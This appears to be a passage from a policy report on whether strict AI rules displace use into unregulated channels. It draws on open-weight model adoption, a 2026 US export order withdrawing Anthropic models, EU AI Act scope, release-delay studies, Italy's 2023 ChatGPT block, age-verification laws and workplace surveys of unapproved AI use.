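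Finally, Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure includes organisations that only suspected such use, and one employee was enough for an organisation to count. The tools were public services, not models run on the organisation's own machines, and they were prohibited by employers, not the state. The survey is therefore better evidence about workplaces than about open-weight models.

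Based on this evidence, a ban would very likely lead to some evasion. But Gomes's argument holds only if the hidden use would do more harm than the restriction prevents, and the evidence doesn't establish that.

Gomes suggests two ways to limit the problem. First, subsidising monitored cloud services should keep more users where auditors can see them. Brazil offers some support for this, since more very small firms registered when the government halved their monthly payment. Second, building checks into AI chips could let governments verify how people use them even when the models are open, though existing chips would run without such checks for years. Gomes also concedes that if the chip rules were too demanding, the cost of complying could push users towards ungoverned alternatives.

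### A model of how developers respond

Rules can also change how many open-weight models there are. Qiu and colleagues model a market in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company adapts it to a field such as medicine. The developer chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and imposes a cost on models that fall short. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.

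Opening the model costs the developer some revenue and the work of a proper release. In return, it gains reputation and saves on servers, because users run the model themselves. If the final model's performance and the revenue shares stay the same, the developer prefers meeting the openness threshold to staying closed when

*p* > *θ*(*δα*₁ + *α*₀ − *εα*₁ − *cα*₁)

Here *p* is the regulatory cost of being closed and *θ* is the openness threshold. The model's performance is *α*₀ before the specialist adapts it and *α*₁ afterwards. In the brackets, *δα*₁ is the revenue the developer would earn from a fully closed model, *α*₀ is the cost of a fully open release, *εα*₁ is the gain in reputation and *cα*₁ is the saving on servers.

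Suppose both performance figures are 1, *δ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01. The bracket then equals 1.39. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer opens the model if keeping it closed costs more than about 0.70. At a cost of 0.60, the developer pays and keeps the model closed.

In that last case, the first of the model's three outcomes, the rule makes both companies worse off without making any AI model more open. If the threshold and the cost are both very high, the developer may not release its AI model at all.

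The second outcome occurs when the developer's model is weak. A closed version would earn little, and the specialist can improve an open one a lot, so a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off. The third outcome is possible when the model is stronger. In that case, the rule leads the developer to open its model, and the specialist gains and builds a better product, but the developer loses revenue.

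Based on the model, exempting open AI models from the rules may enlarge the informal channel. When rules make closed models more expensive to offer, some developers release open ones instead, which gives users who want to leave the formal channel better options. Developers of the strongest models are the least likely to do this because they have the most revenue to lose. The EU's exemption is also narrower than the model's because it doesn't cover AI models that pose a systemic risk or make money.

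The results depend on the cost and revenue functions that Qiu and colleagues assume. They treat greater openness and performance as generally good, but acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks. A rule that benefits both companies in the model could therefore still harm other people.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, a US government order took leading hosted models away from their users. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another new model, Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.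 The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said other public models could do the same things. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

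Some federal agencies and companies got Mythos 5 back first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The withdrawal had lasted 19 days.

Some business users said the episode had changed their minds about open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* summarises interviews by the news agency AFP. Haitham Mengad, a co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, said Fable had transformed the company's work and that its withdrawal was pivotal in deciding that open alternatives deserved more consideration. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, said a business built on one closed model becomes much less reliable if somebody can suddenly cut off access. The article doesn't quote either of them as saying they had moved to an open-weight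 model because of the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can use freely, the day after the order. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later. They call these announcements responses to US policy. Z.ai could have changed its marketing overnight, but it can't have trained the model in a day, so GLM-5.2 would have competed with Fable 5 that summer even without the order.

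Anthropic's customers couldn't keep Fable 5 at any price, so they were more like Americans whose bank stopped offering mortgages than like a Brazilian shopkeeper deciding whether to register. Customers in Europe are in a similar position when a provider delays a release there.

### The order, lower prices and better models

The available usage data come mostly from OpenRouter and Vercel (2026), two companies that pass developers' requests on to many models. Use of open-weight models grew a lot in both datasets in 2026, but much of the growth on OpenRouter came before the order. The figures below count tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, unless otherwise marked in the table.

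| When in 2026 | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have 55% of OpenRouter's traffic | PYMNTS |
| April | Open-weight models have 11% of Vercel's traffic | Vercel |
| Mid-April | Chinese open-weight labs have over half of the OpenRouter traffic tracked | Codesota |
| 12 June–1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | Anthropic |
| June | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have 33% of OpenRouter's traffic | PYMNTS |
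| June | Open-weight models have 29% of Vercel's traffic | Vercel |
| August | DeepSeek overtakes Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter | Mozilla |

The order came at the very end of the period in which the figure fell from 55% to 33%, so it probably explains little of that fall. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) shows that Chinese open-weight labs had already grown from almost nothing to more than half of the tracked traffic by mid-April. The order could explain more of the change in Vercel's figures, where the open-weight share nearly tripled between April and June. But some of that increase could have come before the order, in May or early June, and the arrival of GLM-5.2 in June may also have contributed.

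Fable 5's users can't account for much of the shift. Anthropic withdrew the model after only four days on sale, when it had reached 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. Its users could go back to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier, which was much easier than setting up a new model. Use of Fable 5 would probably have kept growing, so the order may also have sent some potential users elsewhere.

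Price is a more convincing explanation. On Vercel, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June but received less than 4% of spending, so the average token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), summarising a report by the broadcaster CNBC, says the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify used Chinese open-weight models to save money while adding features. Anthropic still took at least 72% of spending in every use that Vercel classed as high-stakes. Companies seem to have moved routine, lower-stakes work first.

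Open-weight models kept gaining after Anthropic restored Fable 5. In August they made up eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models. Lower prices and better models would explain this, as would a lasting fear of another withdrawal. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which offers one way to test these explanations. If customers had chosen DeepSeek mainly for its price, many should have left in the following months. Customers worried about American export controls would have had more reason to stay. Mozilla collected its data on 1 September, too soon to see which happened.

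These data also leave out the most hidden kind of use, such as models run on private servers. Developers who use OpenRouter or Vercel have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably respond more quickly than most companies. The order seems to have added to a shift that was already under way for other reasons, and its immediate effect was probably small. Measuring that effect properly would mean tracking what Fable 5's former customers used in June and whether they came back in July.

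Users may not always have a strong open-weight model to move to. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that if models as capable as Mythos are dangerous, China won't want them to be open either. Chinese developers might then keep their best models on their own servers. Users leaving an American service would then have to choose between a Chinese service and an older model they could run themselves.

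## Would AI providers or users move across borders?

Users in a strict country can leave the formal channel by subscribing to a service run abroad, as well as by using an open-weight model. Providers may withhold a product from the strict country while selling it elsewhere, or move their staff or legal home to a country with milder rules.

When a provider withholds a service from a strict country, users there can switch to a rival that complies, use an offshore service or do without, so withholding doesn't necessarily push them into unregulated channels. Relocation affects those users only if the provider then serves them from abroad or stops serving them.

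### Which moves EU law covers

The EU AI Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU and deployers based there. Under *Article 2*, it also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if the output of their system "is used in the Union".

Suppose a German bank lawfully sends its loan applicants' data to a company in India, whose system scores the applicants and returns the scores. Nobody has sold or run the system in the EU, but the Act still covers it because of the rule on output. The European Commission's *Recital 22* says the rule's purpose is to prevent circumvention and protect people in the EU.

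The recital's wording is narrower than the article's, since it refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union". This could matter if a provider blocks European customers and one gets in anyway. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't bind them, so it is unclear whether the provider would have duties in that case. A business customer in the EU is a deployer wherever its supplier is based, but a person who uses AI for purely private purposes has no deployer duties.

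| Response | Example | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider withholds | An American developer doesn't launch a model in the EU | No |
| Provider relocates and keeps its customers | A Paris start-up moves to Singapore but still sells in Germany | Yes |
| Provider relocates and leaves the market | The same start-up stops selling in the EU | No, unless someone still uses its output there |
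| Business uses an offshore service | A Dutch employer ranks applicants with a tool sold only in Asia | Yes for the employer, less clearly for the provider |
| Private person uses an offshore service | A student in Lyon plans a holiday with a foreign chatbot | Not for the student |

A model withheld from the EU can still reach users there inside another company's product. Suppose a Canadian company builds a hiring tool on an American model and sells the tool in Spain. According to the law firm Freshfields, the American developer generally counts as the model's provider in the EU, unless it has clearly excluded use there. In that case the Canadian company becomes the provider, though it may know little about how the model was trained. Withholding a model therefore protects its developer but makes the model riskier for other companies to build on.

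The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both are American companies with many European customers, so they have a lot to lose by ignoring the Commission. A small foreign provider with no European staff or assets has less reason to respond.

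### How often providers have held models back

Withholding is the best documented of these responses. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count models affected in both places twice.

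The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as too little computing power or missing language support. Data-protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but EU developers could use the model through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans.

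The study points to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how data-protection law applies to language models as reasons why the EU had more delays than the UK. The text of the law can't easily explain the difference, since the two have broadly similar data-protection laws. Market size doesn't easily explain it either, since the smaller British market should be easier to skip.

Slow guidance can be enough to keep a provider out of the EU. Suppose a provider has worldwide revenue of €1 billion, so its maximum fine under the AI Act is €30 million. It would earn a profit of €12 million in the EU before compliance costs of €10 million. If it knows how to comply, it enters the market and keeps €2 million. If the rule is so unclear that the provider sees a 20% chance of the full fine even after doing its best, the expected fine is €6 million, and it would expect to lose €4 million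 by entering. If its EU profit before compliance costs were €50 million, it would enter either way.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that they became enforceable in August, after the data ended. The finding therefore can't show how providers will respond to enforcement, let alone to the high-risk duties due in December 2027.

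Delays had also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public releases in the EU or the UK. The study suggests that the companies had got better at complying and that regulators had clarified the rules. Some new models, such as Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations. According to the study, American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than European regulation. The US export controls of June 2026 are one example. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) described another long wait.

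The reasons for the delays are less certain than their number, because GovAI inferred them from public sources. A company lobbying against a rule also has an incentive to blame it for delays. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly cite European regulation when they hold back products, including the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for the largest platforms). GovAI's study doesn't support the claim that the AI Act has caused delays so far, although the companies' complaints also cover tools and services that the study didn't count.

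The study also doesn't show what Europeans did while they waited. If they used another model that followed European law, the delay didn't push them into unregulated channels.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT gave researchers a chance to see what users do when a service disappears. The country's data-protection authority imposed the block over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted it in late April, after OpenAI responded to them.

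The best-known result comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared more than 8,000 professional software developers in Italy, Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered, and that use of tools for getting round internet blocks increased. The popular reading is that the ban did serious economic damage and that people quickly evaded it.

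The 50% figure depends on a single measure, whether a developer published a new software version on a given day. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of this fell by 1.2 percentage points from its usual level of about 2.4%. Their other activity, such as submitting code, didn't change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Some of the affected developers may have postponed a release while they kept writing code.

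A year later, the same researchers replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and used several measures of output. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of developers' work, except that developers closed "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks) less often.

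Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to do some work on GitHub in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers' overall output didn't change, but their daily chance of closing an issue fell from about 2% to 1.2%. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the evidence for the rise in accepted changes remains strong, but the evidence for the fall in closed issues is weaker.

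The larger study removes most of the support for the first half of the popular reading. It is also consistent with the opposite view, that inexperienced developers did better without a chatbot whose code was often wrong. Neither result is strong evidence about what a similar block would do today, because AI models write far better code than in 2023 and developers rely on them much more.

The evidence of evasion survived, but Kreitmeir and Raschky call it tentative. On the first working day after the block, an index of Google searches about circumvention tools rose 52 points more than expected in Italy. The effect faded over the next three days. Use of one such tool was about 9% higher than expected over the week. These figures cover all Italian internet users and don't show how many people were trying to reach ChatGPT or how many succeeded, so nobody can calculate a displacement rate from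 them.

Many developers didn't need to evade the block because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available, as did some rival chatbots. A developer who switched to Copilot was still using a lawful service, so the small effect on output doesn't imply that most people evaded the block.

### What happened when websites had to check ages

Pornography laws provide much better measurements of how people respond to online restrictions. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked visitors from nearly all of these states instead of checking their ages. Some other sites complied in some form, but Pornhub's two biggest rivals ignored the laws.

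Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed about 555,000 devices belonging to adults from 2022 to 2024. They compared browsing in states where Pornhub had shut down with browsing in states where it was still available. Their data included where each device's owner lived, so they could include people who got around a block by hiding their location.

The table shows how time spent on the 25 most popular adult sites changed in the second month after a shutdown. A site counts as complying if it checked ages or blocked visitors from the state.

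| What happened to the time | Hours out of every 100 | Share of the time on complying sites |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the law | 50 | – |
| It stayed on complying sites, because users got round the restriction | 30 | 59% |
| It moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21% |
| It stopped | 10 | 21% |

If we treat time on complying sites as the formal channel, the displacement rate is about 80%, far above the roughly 17% for American mortgages after the financial crisis. The laws still had some effect, since total time on all adult sites fell by 8%.

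Time on Pornhub, the largest site, fell by 54%, so anyone who monitored only that site would have greatly overestimated that effect. Pornhub's own visitor records would have been even more misleading, because people who got round the block appeared to be somewhere else, leaving almost no recorded visits from the blocked states.

Other studies found a shift in the same direction. *Age verification and public adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that searches for a major site that ignored the law rose by 48.1% within three months. Brown and colleagues point out that search data are better at showing that people are moving than at showing how many.

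Almost all the time that shifted went to the two large, well-known rivals, and there was no meaningful move to the more than 200,000 smaller adult sites in the data. A strict AI rule might similarly send people to a famous foreign chatbot before an obscure one, which would make displacement easier for a regulator to find.

The 80% rate is probably higher than most AI deployment rules would produce. Pornhub's visitors lost the service completely, even adults willing to prove their age. The alternatives were free and very similar, and visitors had little fear of punishment. A European bank that wants to score borrowers will still be able to buy a compliant system, and it risks a fine if it uses a non-compliant one. Private users of a consumer chatbot are more like Pornhub's visitors, especially if the provider withdraws the chatbot from their country.

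The study doesn't cover children, whom the laws were meant to protect, and the indirect evidence about them conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them got round the blocks. But on computers in homes with children, use fell more than in homes without them. The data also leave out private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most visits to adult sites come from phones. Brown and colleagues followed each shutdown for only about two months, so they may have missed slower changes.

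Half the original time was spent on sites that never complied, so in this case the providers that stayed and ignored the law mattered more than users' attempts to get round it. Pornhub's owner is in Canada and the two rivals' owner is in the Czech Republic, so being abroad doesn't explain which sites complied. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub complied because it was more prominent and had already been through a scandal, and that its rivals counted on state laws being hard to enforce against foreign companies. A foreign AI provider could likewise keep serving Europeans without following the Act, and its customers wouldn't have to evade anything.

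### Would countries compete to be lenient?

Some researchers expect AI companies to seek out lenient countries. Nussbaum, a security scholar, compares the problem to offshore finance and shipping. In *Offshore* (2023), Nussbaum imagines a company that makes election misinformation for a party in a neighbouring country. To avoid its home rules, the company spreads the work across borders, with a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm from Ireland and a data centre in Brazil. Shipowners already do something similar by registering ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules. Nussbaum argues that software should be even harder to control, since ships are large and traceable.

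The comparison with ship registration fits the misinformation company better than it fits an ordinary business. Registering a ship in Panama helps its owner because many rules depend on where the ship is registered. A hiring company that moves to Panama but keeps its Dutch customers gains only if it becomes harder to investigate or fine. The misinformation company was never going to comply, so it would move in order to be harder to investigate.

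*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a trade-off for governments. If countries have different rules, companies can exploit the mildest ones (regulatory arbitrage). If each country applies its own rules to everything its residents use, arbitrage gets harder, but companies face many conflicting requirements and may skip some markets. Countries with similar interests could form clubs with common rules. But governments also use AI, privacy and copyright rules to help their own industries, and Lancieri et al. expect this to pull countries towards isolation.

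Companies also try to influence this competition. A provider can threaten to leave a market to get a milder rule, even if it would never leave. If a government believes every such threat, it will weaken rules that wouldn't have driven anyone away.

Lancieri and colleagues take their examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing rather than from AI, and Nussbaum's article warns of a risk without measuring it. Neither shows that AI providers have relocated because of strict deployment rules. Such moves would be hard to identify, because a founder who leaves Paris for San Francisco may be going there for investors or engineers.

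The opposing claim is that a large market's rules spread to other countries, a process legal scholars call the Brussels effect. A provider that must meet strict European rules may find it cheaper to sell the same compliant product everywhere than to maintain two versions. The effect should be strongest for features that are hard to vary by country. For example, a developer can't easily remove personal data from a finished model for Europeans alone, so a European rule on training data could change the model for everyone. Launch dates are easy to vary, and the delays GovAI recorded show that companies do release products later in some countries than in others.

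The age-verification laws offer some evidence that rules can spread in this way. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-checking services on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, which require age checks, and on more than 500 in New York, which doesn't. Sites may have run the checks in New York because it was simpler to treat all visitors alike. But the researchers also found that compliance was low among sites that described themselves as mainly for adults.

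The AI Act may have a similar mix of reach and weak compliance. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, found that many of the published summaries lacked important information. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but didn't say which version they had used. If the 39 published and 20 missing summaries make up the full list, about a third of those due hadn't appeared when enforcement began. Many of these providers seem to have stayed in Europe without fully complying.

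Europe has less influence over developers that don't depend on selling there. A lab that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe loses no revenue if the Commission bars it from the market. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the leading open-weight models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese labs, and argues that Europe has "very little impact" on the supply of these models even though its companies and public agencies rely on it.

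## Do workplace limits on AI lead to hidden use?

Workers who lose access to an AI tool can open a free chatbot account on their phone, without a foreign provider or their own server. Public rules can lead to this indirectly, because the legal duties fall on the employer but the employee decides which tool to open.

Suppose a European bank gives its staff a general chatbot, and some loan officers start asking it which borderline applicants to accept. From December 2027, that could make the bank the deployer of a high-risk system. The bank can't read every conversation, so it switches the chatbot off for everyone. One marketing employee had used it only to tidy up meeting notes, which the high-risk rules don't cover. The employee now pastes the same notes, including clients' names, into a personal chatbot account that the bank can't see.

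Hidden AI use at work resembles off-the-books hiring by registered firms (the intensive margin), but those firms choose to do it and save the payroll tax. With hidden AI use, the worker gets the benefit and the firm may not know. A closer match is an employee at an authorised lender who offers private loans to customers the company has rejected.

Most workplace limits on AI so far have come from sources other than deployment rules. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Apple and Goldman Sachs were among the other companies that began with blanket bans, as reported in the Irish Times article *Bosses struggle to police workers’ use of AI* (2024). Bans have since become rare, at least in Denmark, where only about 6% of workers in occupations exposed to chatbots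 faced an explicit ban by late 2024, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Bans persisted among financial advisers, who handle sensitive data, and legal professionals, who need a high degree of accuracy.

### How many people use unapproved tools?

Survey estimates of unapproved AI use range from about a fifth of workers to three-quarters. The lowest comes from the computer maker Lenovo (HRD, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*), and the highest from the careers website Resume Now (HRD, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*). The estimates in between come from the security company BlackFog (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*), the news site Cybernews (Journal of Accountancy, *Lurking in the shadows*), and Microsoft (Microsoft, *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools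 raising security concerns for UK organisations*).

| Survey | Respondents | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 in 12 countries, at organisations with 1,000 or more workers | AI use outside the IT department's oversight | 20–33% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 in the UK and US, at companies with over 500 employees | Using tools the employer hasn't approved | 49% |
| Microsoft | 2,003 in the UK | Using unapproved consumer tools every week | 51% |
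| Cybernews | Over 1,000 in the US | Using tools the employer hasn't formally approved | 59% |
| Microsoft | The same 2,003 | Ever having used unapproved consumer tools at work | 71% |
| Resume Now | 1,020 | Using tools they found themselves | 76% |

Much of the spread in the survey figures comes from how the questions are worded. Microsoft's own figure is 20 percentage points lower for weekly use than for any use at all. Resume Now's question would count someone who found a tool and then got their boss's permission to use it.

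A 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn is often quoted for its finding that 78% of AI users bring their own AI tools to work. Only 75% of the knowledge workers in that study used AI at work, so about 59% of all the knowledge workers brought their own tools (0.75 × 0.78).

The biggest ambiguity is the word "unapproved", which doesn't necessarily mean "banned". In the Cybernews survey, 59% of employees used unapproved tools, but only 10% said their company strictly prohibited them, while 23% said it had no official policy and 16% didn't know whether it had one. Even if everyone who reported a strict ban was breaking it, about five in six users of unapproved tools were not defying one, as far as they knew.

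*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers in a survey for the software company PagerDuty admitted to secretly using banned tools. That figure is hard to take at face value, because far fewer workers seem to face a strict ban at all. Perhaps the respondents counted any tool their employer discouraged.

The companies paying for these surveys usually sell products meant to address the problem. BlackFog sells protection against data leaks. Microsoft sells AI to businesses, and its UK chief executive used the survey to argue that "only enterprise-grade AI" gives companies the security they need. Sponsors therefore have a reason to ask broad questions and lead with the largest answer, though this doesn't make the numbers false. Microsoft opened with 71% rather than 51%. Commercial interest can't fully explain why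 the surveys' figures differ, since Lenovo also sells workplace technology and reported the lowest one.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey backed by a university and the consultancy KPMG, asked more directly about breaking rules. Of its 48,000 respondents, 58% regularly used AI at work, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Those breaches could include putting the wrong data into an approved tool, so the 44% figure doesn't measure only the use of unapproved tools.

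### Strict limits or nothing to use?

Many of these workers had no approved AI tool, so if they open a personal account, a rule hasn't pushed them away from one. In the Resume Now survey, 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance for using AI. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no tools.

Some employers may have provided no AI tools because they feared legal trouble. In that case, a public rule would have stopped approved use from starting, which could do as much damage as ending it. But these surveys asked employees, who often can't know whether their company hasn't bought a tool because of legal caution, a small budget or a manager's delay.

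Other workers have an approved tool but find it inadequate for some of their needs. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved tools, but 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Habit also matters, as 41% of Microsoft's respondents said they used consumer tools because they were accustomed to them at home, compared with 28% who said their company offered no approved option.

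Not all of this use is hidden. According to Journal of Accountancy, 57% of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used such tools themselves. Employees whose managers also use unapproved tools are probably hiding their own use from the IT department, if they are hiding it at all.

Workers also conceal AI use for reasons other than workplace limits. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. Someone who hides from colleagues that a chatbot wrote a report may have used the company's own chatbot.

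The surveys therefore show a lot of unapproved use, but little of it can safely be attributed to strict rules. Testing whether strict rules push workers into unapproved use requires comparing workers who face a ban with similar workers who don't.

### What happens under a ban

The best comparison of this kind comes from Denmark. In late 2024 Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official employment records. The researchers had no product to sell, and they used Statistics Denmark's registers to check that the respondents resembled the workforce they came from.

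Workers whose employer banned chatbots were about a third as likely to have used one for work as similar workers in the same occupation. Across the whole sample, about 60% had used one. If the ban caused the entire difference, it would cut the number of users among 100 workers from about 60 to 20. Forty would stop and 20 would continue in secret, a displacement rate of about 33%.

A public rule would have a smaller effect than that, because not every employer would respond with a ban. Suppose 1,000 people use approved AI tools at work, and a new rule leads the employers of 150 of them to withdraw the tools. If a third of the 150 switch to personal accounts and the rest stop using AI at work, the rule has pushed 50 people, or 5% of the original 1,000, into hidden use.

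The one-third figure could be too high or too low. The survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, so it includes some who stopped when their employer banned it. Others may have hidden their use from the researchers as well as from their employers. Employers may also be more willing to ban a tool that few of their staff wanted, in which case the ban explains less of the low use. No one tracked the same workers before and after a ban.

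Some people are more willing to break a ban than others. Humlum and Vestergaard found that men used chatbots more than women even where employers prohibited the tools. They cite an experiment in which Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) asked Norwegian students what they would do under different rules. The students showed a similar gender gap, largely because the men said they would keep using the tools despite an explicit ban.

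Gillespie, who co-authored the Melbourne survey, told HR Grapevine (2025) that "if employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing". Harish Peri of the identity-security company Okta makes a stronger claim, which HRD paraphrases as bans tending to drive use out of view "rather than stopping it". The Danish figures fit Gillespie's claim but not Peri's, since a ban seems to stop most use and hide much of the rest.

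*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that banned AI entirely. Three of them used AI anyway on personal laptops and kept it off company devices. One interviewee, who sometimes supervises other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to such use and expected to do so again. Another, whose company allowed only certain models, described their AI use vaguely because they feared that giving details would lead to new restrictions.

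These are only a few people, and they have an unusually strong reason to break the rules. Without AI, finding a chat message can take them a series of keystrokes while colleagues wait in a meeting. They are also the clearest examples of displacement in the workplace evidence, because they responded to their employers' strict limits by moving to devices the employers couldn't monitor.

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT allows a before-and-after comparison, though of investors rather than employees. Researchers found that the information gap between better- and worse-informed investors widened during the block, most of all for companies that few analysts covered (WashU, 2023). This suggests that not all small investors found a way round the block, since it should otherwise have made little difference to them.

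### When employers supply an approved tool

Approved tools seem to draw people away from personal accounts. The 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* from Netskope, which sells security software, is based on its customers' network traffic. Over a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports a similar fall in Europe, from 79% to 43%.

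But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year. If the shares apply to an organisation that started with 100 users, the result looks like this:

| Type of account | Users at the start | Users a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
| Managed only | 21 | 159 |

The number of people using a personal account rises from 78 to 141, though their share falls by about two-fifths. An employer that tracked only the share would think the problem was shrinking. The calculation is rough because it combines an average growth rate with percentages from many organisations. It also leaves out what would have happened without the managed accounts. Personal use might have grown even faster.

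The share of AI users who switch between the two kinds of account also grew, from 4% to 9%. Netskope takes this as a sign that approved tools still lack convenience or features that staff want. Some staff may keep an old account for the things it does better.

Employer initiatives probably explain part of the growth in users. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the Danish study, compared similar workers under different employer initiatives. Among those whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had used one for work. The share was 57% where the employer only supplied a chatbot, 76% where it only encouraged use, and 93% where it did both and offered training. A survey of 1,136 American nurses, *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, likewise found that use of generative AI was associated with training and workplace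 support.

These are associations, and workers who are keen on AI may choose employers who encourage its use. They also combine approved and unapproved use. An employer that supplies a chatbot to bring hidden use into the open should probably expect more AI use overall.

Netskope also concludes that blocking works. The number of AI apps it tracks grew fivefold in a year, but the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. But a company's network monitoring generally doesn't cover an employee's own phone or laptop on another connection. The software professionals who moved to personal laptops would have appeared to stop using AI in data like these.

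### Doctors and medical-device law

In medicine, for example, a public rule already covers this kind of use. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass a conformity assessment before doctors use it on patients. ChatGPT hasn't passed one, so a hospital can't make it an approved diagnostic tool just by buying a licence.

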